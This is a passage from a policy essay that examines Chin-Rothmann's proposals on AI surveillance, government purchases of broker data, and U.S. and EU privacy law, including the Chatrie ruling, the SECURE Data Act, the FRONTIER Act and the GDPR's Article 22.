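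Jake Laperruque, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, compares a government purchase of data to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key to a tenant's home. A landlord can't consent to a search of the tenant's home, because the privacy at stake is the tenant's, but a shopkeeper can sell the police his own sales records. The two sides disagree about whether a location history is more like the tenant's home or the shopkeeper's records.

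The Supreme Court has since strengthened cell phone users' privacy rights in *Chatrie v. United States*. The case began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Police used a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been near the scene. When Chin wrote, a trial judge had found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because police had acted in good faith.

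On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that obtaining the Location History data was a search, even though the data covered only a short period and Google held it. The Court compared Location History to emails, photographs and calendars, which users treat as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. It left the lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable. Kerr had supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026).

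The ruling does not settle the question of government purchases. Justice Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information" (quoted in WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026), and Kerr's side can point out that a buyer demands nothing. It could also argue that nobody uses a broker's file as a personal journal, the way some people use Location History. But that second argument conflicts with *Carpenter*, which protected records that most phone users don't know exist.

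Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, say it now makes little sense for Fourth Amendment protection to depend on whether the government paid for the data. That seems to me a correct reading of the Court's reasoning, though a court could still treat a sale differently. They don't expect courts to settle the question soon, because agencies buy in secret and people can't challenge purchases they don't know about. ICE also has another argument, that location data raises no Fourth Amendment concern when it is tied to an advertising ID instead of a phone number. This argument is weak because a few locations can easily single out a person.

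### Two doors

Chin wanted Congress to act without waiting for the courts. Her model was a 2012 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, under which data can pass from a company to the state only if there are legal safeguards on both sides. Two researchers she cites describe this as a "double door".

To restrict companies that sell data, she proposed a national privacy law that would require data minimization. The weather app could use the woman's location for the forecast but could not keep it or sell it to a broker. Brokers would also have to register with the FTC, which would run a single website where people could opt out of all broker transfers.

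Chin-Rothmann proposed that Congress require agencies to get a warrant before buying personal data, and limit how long they could keep it and what else they could do with it. Until then, she said, agencies should either stop buying from brokers or obtain warrants voluntarily. She applied the same interim rule to scraping public photos and posts, and to running face searches on commercial databases. Her proposals would also normally require agencies, after an investigation, to notify identifiable people whose sensitive data they had obtained.

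Europe's experience suggests that restricting data sellers alone is not enough. The European Union has had a strict general privacy law since 2018, yet in 2022 a Dutch oversight committee revealed that the country's intelligence agencies had hired companies to analyze commercial data. Restricting only what U.S. agencies can buy would also leave a gap, because foreign governments and private buyers could still purchase the data.

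There is a serious case for letting agencies buy commercial data. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence wrote that purchased data "clearly provides intelligence value". Medicare's administrators, the tax authorities and the Department of Veterans Affairs have used aggregated data to predict fraudulent or mistaken payments. A warrant requires probable cause, which an agency won't have for each of the millions of honest people whose payments it checks. A strict warrant rule would therefore effectively ban this screening.

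Chin replied that agencies and companies reuse data. Thomson Reuters marketed its CLEAR database as a source of credit histories for people without credit cards, but ICE reportedly used it until 2021 to help enforce deportations. The database covers at least 400 million people. She concluded that agencies need firm limits even when their purpose is legitimate. The CLEAR example supports banning reuse more than requiring a warrant for every fraud check. Congress could let a benefits agency screen payments but forbid it to share the data with ICE, which would be consistent with Chin's own proposal to limit secondary uses.

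Her answer on national security is stronger. Foreign agencies may be able to buy the same data that American agencies can. In 2016, the company PlanetRisk accidentally detected U.S. military operations in Syria from soldiers' phone data. Reducing the supply of this data would deprive American agencies of some intelligence, but it would also protect the people who work for them.

### Purchases and limits since 2025

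Agencies have not adopted her moratorium. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed in early 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' location data, according to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2026). Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access* reports that immigration and border agencies have signed a $22.8 million contract for CLEAR and bought real-time phone tracking through brokers such as Pen-Link, and that the Border Patrol gained access to Clearview's face search in February 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (2026) warns that the government can now investigate a protester from only a screenshot of their face.

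The main bill against such purchases is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, first introduced in 2021. It would require agencies to get a warrant or court order to buy Americans' data from a broker if they would need one to compel a phone or internet company to hand it over. Chin supported the idea but said the bill would not cover data that a broker gave away for free, and that its definitions might leave out face data and algorithmic inferences, the parts of the trade that matter most for AI.

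The House approved the bill in 2024, and the Senate voted on the same reform as an amendment to a surveillance bill, but the surveillance bill became law without it (Demand Progress, 2026). In 2026, supporters put a ban on data purchases by federal law enforcement into the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would also renew Section 702, the law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. They hoped the need to renew Section 702 would force a vote, but Congress let the law expire on June 12. Surveillance under it can continue until March 2027 because a court had already approved it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), so Congress has had less reason to hurry.

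Some limits now come from AI companies' contracts. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant. OpenAI made an agreement with the department, then added wording against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. This wording addresses Chin's concern quite directly, but a contract binds only the company and agency that signed it, and they can change it without approval from Congress or a court.

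## What the Blueprint, the 2023 order and Congress left uncovered

Contracts like OpenAI's protect few people, so most protection has to come from federal rules. By the time Chin-Rothmann published the CSIS explainer in July 2024, the Biden White House had issued two documents on AI with privacy provisions, and a House committee had just shelved the main privacy bill. She discusses the White House documents only briefly and mostly describes their contents.

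### The Blueprint

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles for automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect data privacy. People should know when a system affects them and why, and be able to turn to a human where appropriate.

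The privacy principle is close to Chin-Rothmann's own position. Under it, developers should collect "only data strictly necessary for the specific context" and rely on consent only where people can meaningfully give it. The principle also gives extra protection to inferences in sensitive areas such as health and work, so it would cover a broker's guess that someone is depressed, which HIPAA does not.

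The CSIS explainer quotes the Blueprint's call for "heightened oversight" of surveillance technologies and notes that the Blueprint is nonbinding. It does not mention the Blueprint's legal disclaimer, which says the principles do not "prohibit or limit any lawful activity of a government agency", including police and intelligence work. The agencies that buy location data without a warrant consider the purchases lawful, so even a binding version with that disclaimer would probably not have stopped them.

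Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* called the law enforcement exemption perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation and doubted that companies that profit from AI's opacity would regulate themselves. Janet Haven, who directed the research institute Data & Society, defended the Blueprint in *AI Bill of Rights* against critics who called it unenforceable. She saw it as a shift from industry self-policing to civil rights, and noted that early drafts of the original Bill of Rights were unenforceable too. But the states ratified most of those drafts within a few years, while Congress has not enacted the Blueprint. Chin-Rothmann concluded that only legislation could make the Blueprint's principles mandatory for companies nationwide.

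### The 2023 order and its revocation

President Biden issued an order to federal agencies on October 30, 2023, without waiting for Congress. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to review how agencies buy and use commercially available information, and to consider guidance on the privacy risks. OMB also had to seek advice on improving privacy impact assessments, the reviews that agencies write before they collect personal data in a new system.

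The order also directed agencies to use privacy-enhancing technologies. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Federated learning trains a model where the data is stored, such as on phones or hospital servers, and collects only the updates to the model. These methods help agencies study data safely, but they don't stop data brokers from selling raw records.

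The review of purchases excluded national security, so it missed much of the buying that worried Chin in 2023, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's.

Chin-Rothmann described Biden's 2023 order as one of the first binding actions on AI for federal agencies. It also required developers of certain AI systems to share safety test results with the government, according to Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*. But Digiday reported that it could not force companies to change how they handle data privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expected the order to have a profound indirect influence through its requirements for government vendors (FPF (2023)). The order itself asked Congress to pass a privacy law.

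In October 2024, OMB asked for public comment on agencies' data purchases, but it had not issued guidance when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025.

The safeguards for agencies' own AI systems fared better. In April 2025 OMB replaced the Biden-era rules with a memo, M-25-21, that covers "high-impact" AI, such as a system that largely decides who gets a public benefit. Agencies must test such a system, assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, and give people a way to appeal. The memo dropped the earlier requirements that agencies look for and mitigate algorithmic discrimination and let people opt out where practicable. Like the rules it replaced, it exempts national security systems.

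### The American Privacy Rights Act

Chin-Rothmann had worked on the main obstacles to a federal privacy law since *Bridging the gaps* in 2020. Democrats and Republicans already agreed on much, including rights to see and delete data, but they disagreed on whether the federal law should override state laws (preemption) and whether individuals could sue. She and her co-authors suggested a compromise in which the federal law would override many state rules and people could sue within limits.

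The draft American Privacy Rights Act of April 2024 proposed a similar trade. CSIS's *Modernizing U.S. Commercial Privacy Standards for a Digital Economy* explains that the draft would have overridden conflicting state laws but preserved state consumer protection and civil rights laws. Individuals could have sued over some violations after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan traced the draft's section on civil rights and algorithms to an earlier bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act.

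A new draft on June 20, 2024, dropped that section. It no longer prohibited discriminatory uses of data or required companies to assess the impact of their algorithms, according to Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). Free Press' *Last-Minute Changes to New Privacy Bill Eliminate Essential Civil-Rights Safeguards* objected that the draft also removed the right to opt out of algorithmic decisions about housing, health care and education. The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* quoted a description of the bill as "impossible for civil society to support".

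The cuts were partly a concession to Republicans, but House Majority Leader Steve Scalise still objected to the right to sue, according to the Wikipedia article *American Privacy Rights Act*. The committee canceled its June 27 markup, the session at which members would have amended the bill and voted on it, amid reports that Republican leaders would block the bill whatever the committee decided. The bill expired in January 2025.

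ITIF's *How to Improve the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) argued that the country desperately needed a federal privacy law, but that this bill needed important changes first.

Chin-Rothmann reported the cuts and the cancellation with little comment. She better explained why the cuts matter in her 2023 report, where she argued that no company should use data in ways that could create disparate impact, and that data minimization alone would not prevent this. She also warned that even a good commercial privacy law would affect what data government agencies can buy only indirectly, by reducing the supply.

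### Federal bills in late 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive privacy law. The main proposal in 2026 is the SECURE Data Act, a House Republican bill from Representative John Joyce. It would let people correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, targeted ads, and profiling used for decisions with legal effects, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Companies would need consent to process sensitive data.

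The bill's data minimization rule would let companies collect only what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose, but companies would choose those purposes. A recipe app could list "advertising analytics" in its privacy policy and then collect whatever browsing data was reasonably necessary for that. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the House subcommittee that businesses could continue to use data however they pleased. Chin's much stricter 2023 version of the rule would tie collection to a product that the user explicitly requests and require deletion afterwards.

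Supporters of the bill emphasize the cost of complying with different state laws. Twenty-two states now have privacy laws, and Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses struggle with the differences, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Chin-Rothmann also thinks a national law would reduce uncertainty for small developers. This is a good argument for a single standard, but either a strict or a weak standard could replace the 22 laws. A strict one would cost more to follow, especially if it required regular audits, and small companies have less revenue to cover the expense. Congress could reduce that burden by concentrating the audits on decisions such as hiring, credit and benefits.

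The bill would override all state laws related to its provisions. Representative Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said this would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and California's one-step system for deleting data from all brokers. The California system closely resembles the single opt-out website that Chin wanted the FTC to run.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would preempt state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these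 measures is a statute. EPIC says the FTC has no power to preempt state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states are increasingly passing AI rules anyway.

Colorado, however, abandoned one of the American laws closest to what Chin-Rothmann wanted. Its 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a law that mainly requires notice.

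The leading AI bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began in June with a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect states' rules for companies that use AI or their generally applicable laws. In November Trahan proposed letting states also keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which should help her.

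On the issues Chin-Rothmann raises, the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill, may threaten state protections more than the FRONTIER Act would. It could replace state profiling rules with a weaker opt-out, while the FRONTIER Act would leave state rules on automated hiring or profiling mostly intact.

Narrower privacy measures have made some progress. In June, House leaders agreed on changes to a children's internet safety bill that include privacy and data broker provisions (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill*, 2026). On December 3, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Democrat, introduced the Federal Data Stewardship Act, meant to let Americans hold the administration accountable for how it handles their personal data (*Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*,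 McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but saw no quick path to a law.

### The law she proposes

In the 2024 explainer, Chin-Rothmann recommended a federal law with four parts. Developers and users of AI would be legally required to understand and mitigate privacy risks and the actual effects of their algorithms. They would have to be open about how they process personal data and what results their systems produce. Congress would decide which uses of AI surveillance to allow or ban, and under what conditions. Individuals could opt out of automated decisions and request human review "when reasonably feasible".

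This is an outline, and she doesn't say, for example, which kinds of surveillance Congress should ban. The 2023 report is more specific. It recommends applying data minimization to inferences as well as to the original data, and requiring companies and agencies to audit their automated systems for disparate impact and report the findings to Congress and the FTC. It also recommends letting individuals sue data brokers, but the right she describes is for data practices that lead to discrimination. If a broker sold someone's location history without any discriminatory result, that person might still have to rely on a regulator.

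| | Chin-Rothmann's proposals | SECURE Data Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Only what a product the user requests needs, apart from limited purposes such as security | Whatever is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company discloses |
| Automated decisions | Opt-out, with human review when reasonably feasible | Opt-out from profiling for decisions with a legal effect |
| Enforcement | A better-funded FTC, and lawsuits over discriminatory uses of data | The FTC and state attorneys general |

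The opt-out is the weakest part of her plan, for reasons she gives in her own criticism of notice and consent. A rejected rental applicant may not know that software scored her. If she opts out in advance, the landlord may take longer to consider her and rent to someone else, and a human reviewer may just approve the score. At the hearing on the SECURE Data Act, Representative Cliff Bentz, a Republican, said he often scrolls quickly through privacy policies and clicks "yes". The duties on developers and the limits on data collection are more important because they protect people even if they do nothing.

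Another objection is that AI needs rules for particular uses rather than a general law. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots* recommended separate approaches for sectors such as health care, housing and education, but it also recommended new privacy legislation. Chin-Rothmann's list of permitted and banned surveillance would also set rules for particular uses. But the gaps in HIPAA show the risk of relying on sector rules alone.

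The FRONTIER Act instead regulates the developers of AI models. That suits dangers such as a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack, which data minimization would hardly affect. It would do little about an insurer that uses driving records to set premiums, because that doesn't require an advanced model. Congress could reasonably pass both kinds of law.

### The free speech objection

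Companies can also argue that limits on selling data violate the First Amendment. Vermont once barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing unless the doctors consented, and the Supreme Court held that law unconstitutional in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies used the records to tailor their sales pitches. The Court found that the law discriminated against particular speakers and messages, because Vermont let others, such as academic researchers, have the same information.

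Chin took *Sorrell* seriously and called for more hearings on how to restrict sales of public, aggregated and de-identified data. But the Court's reasoning partly supports her position. The Court said that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, as HIPAA does, would be a different case. A general minimization rule is closer to that kind of law than a ban aimed at marketers is, so the comprehensive law she prefers may be easier to defend than a narrower one.

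Her proposal for publicly accessible information is harder to defend. She would protect it wherever a person's right to privacy outweighs the public interest, but a company or journalist could not easily predict how a court would weigh the two. Clearview AI has cited the First Amendment to defend copying photos from public websites. It agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop giving most private businesses and individuals access to its face database, but a settlement sets no precedent. Chin replies that surveillance also suppresses speech, because people who fear that police are reading their posts may stop writing them. This is a strong argument for limiting police access, but a weaker one for limiting what one private company may sell to another.

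### The European comparison

Chin-Rothmann noted that many of these protections are already law in the European Union. She described Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a right to opt out of automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. European regulators read it more strictly, as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. A company may make such a decision by automated means alone only if it has the person's explicit consent, needs the decision for a contract or has specific legal authority. When it relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human review.

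The word "solely" in Article 22 could let a bank escape the rule by having an employee rubber-stamp decisions based on a credit score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole by ruling, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

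The EU's AI Act bans fewer surveillance practices than Chin-Rothmann's summary implies. She listed predictive policing among the prohibited systems, but the Act as adopted bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban generally doesn't cover place-based forecasts like PredPol's. She also wrote that police may use real-time face recognition in public only to search for missing persons or act against terrorism, but the Act lets them use it to look for suspects in the serious crimes it lists, too.

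The Act imposes duties such as human oversight and data quality checks on other uses, including hiring tools and many border control systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Act exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for national security, so an American law modeled on it would leave the same gap as the 2023 order.
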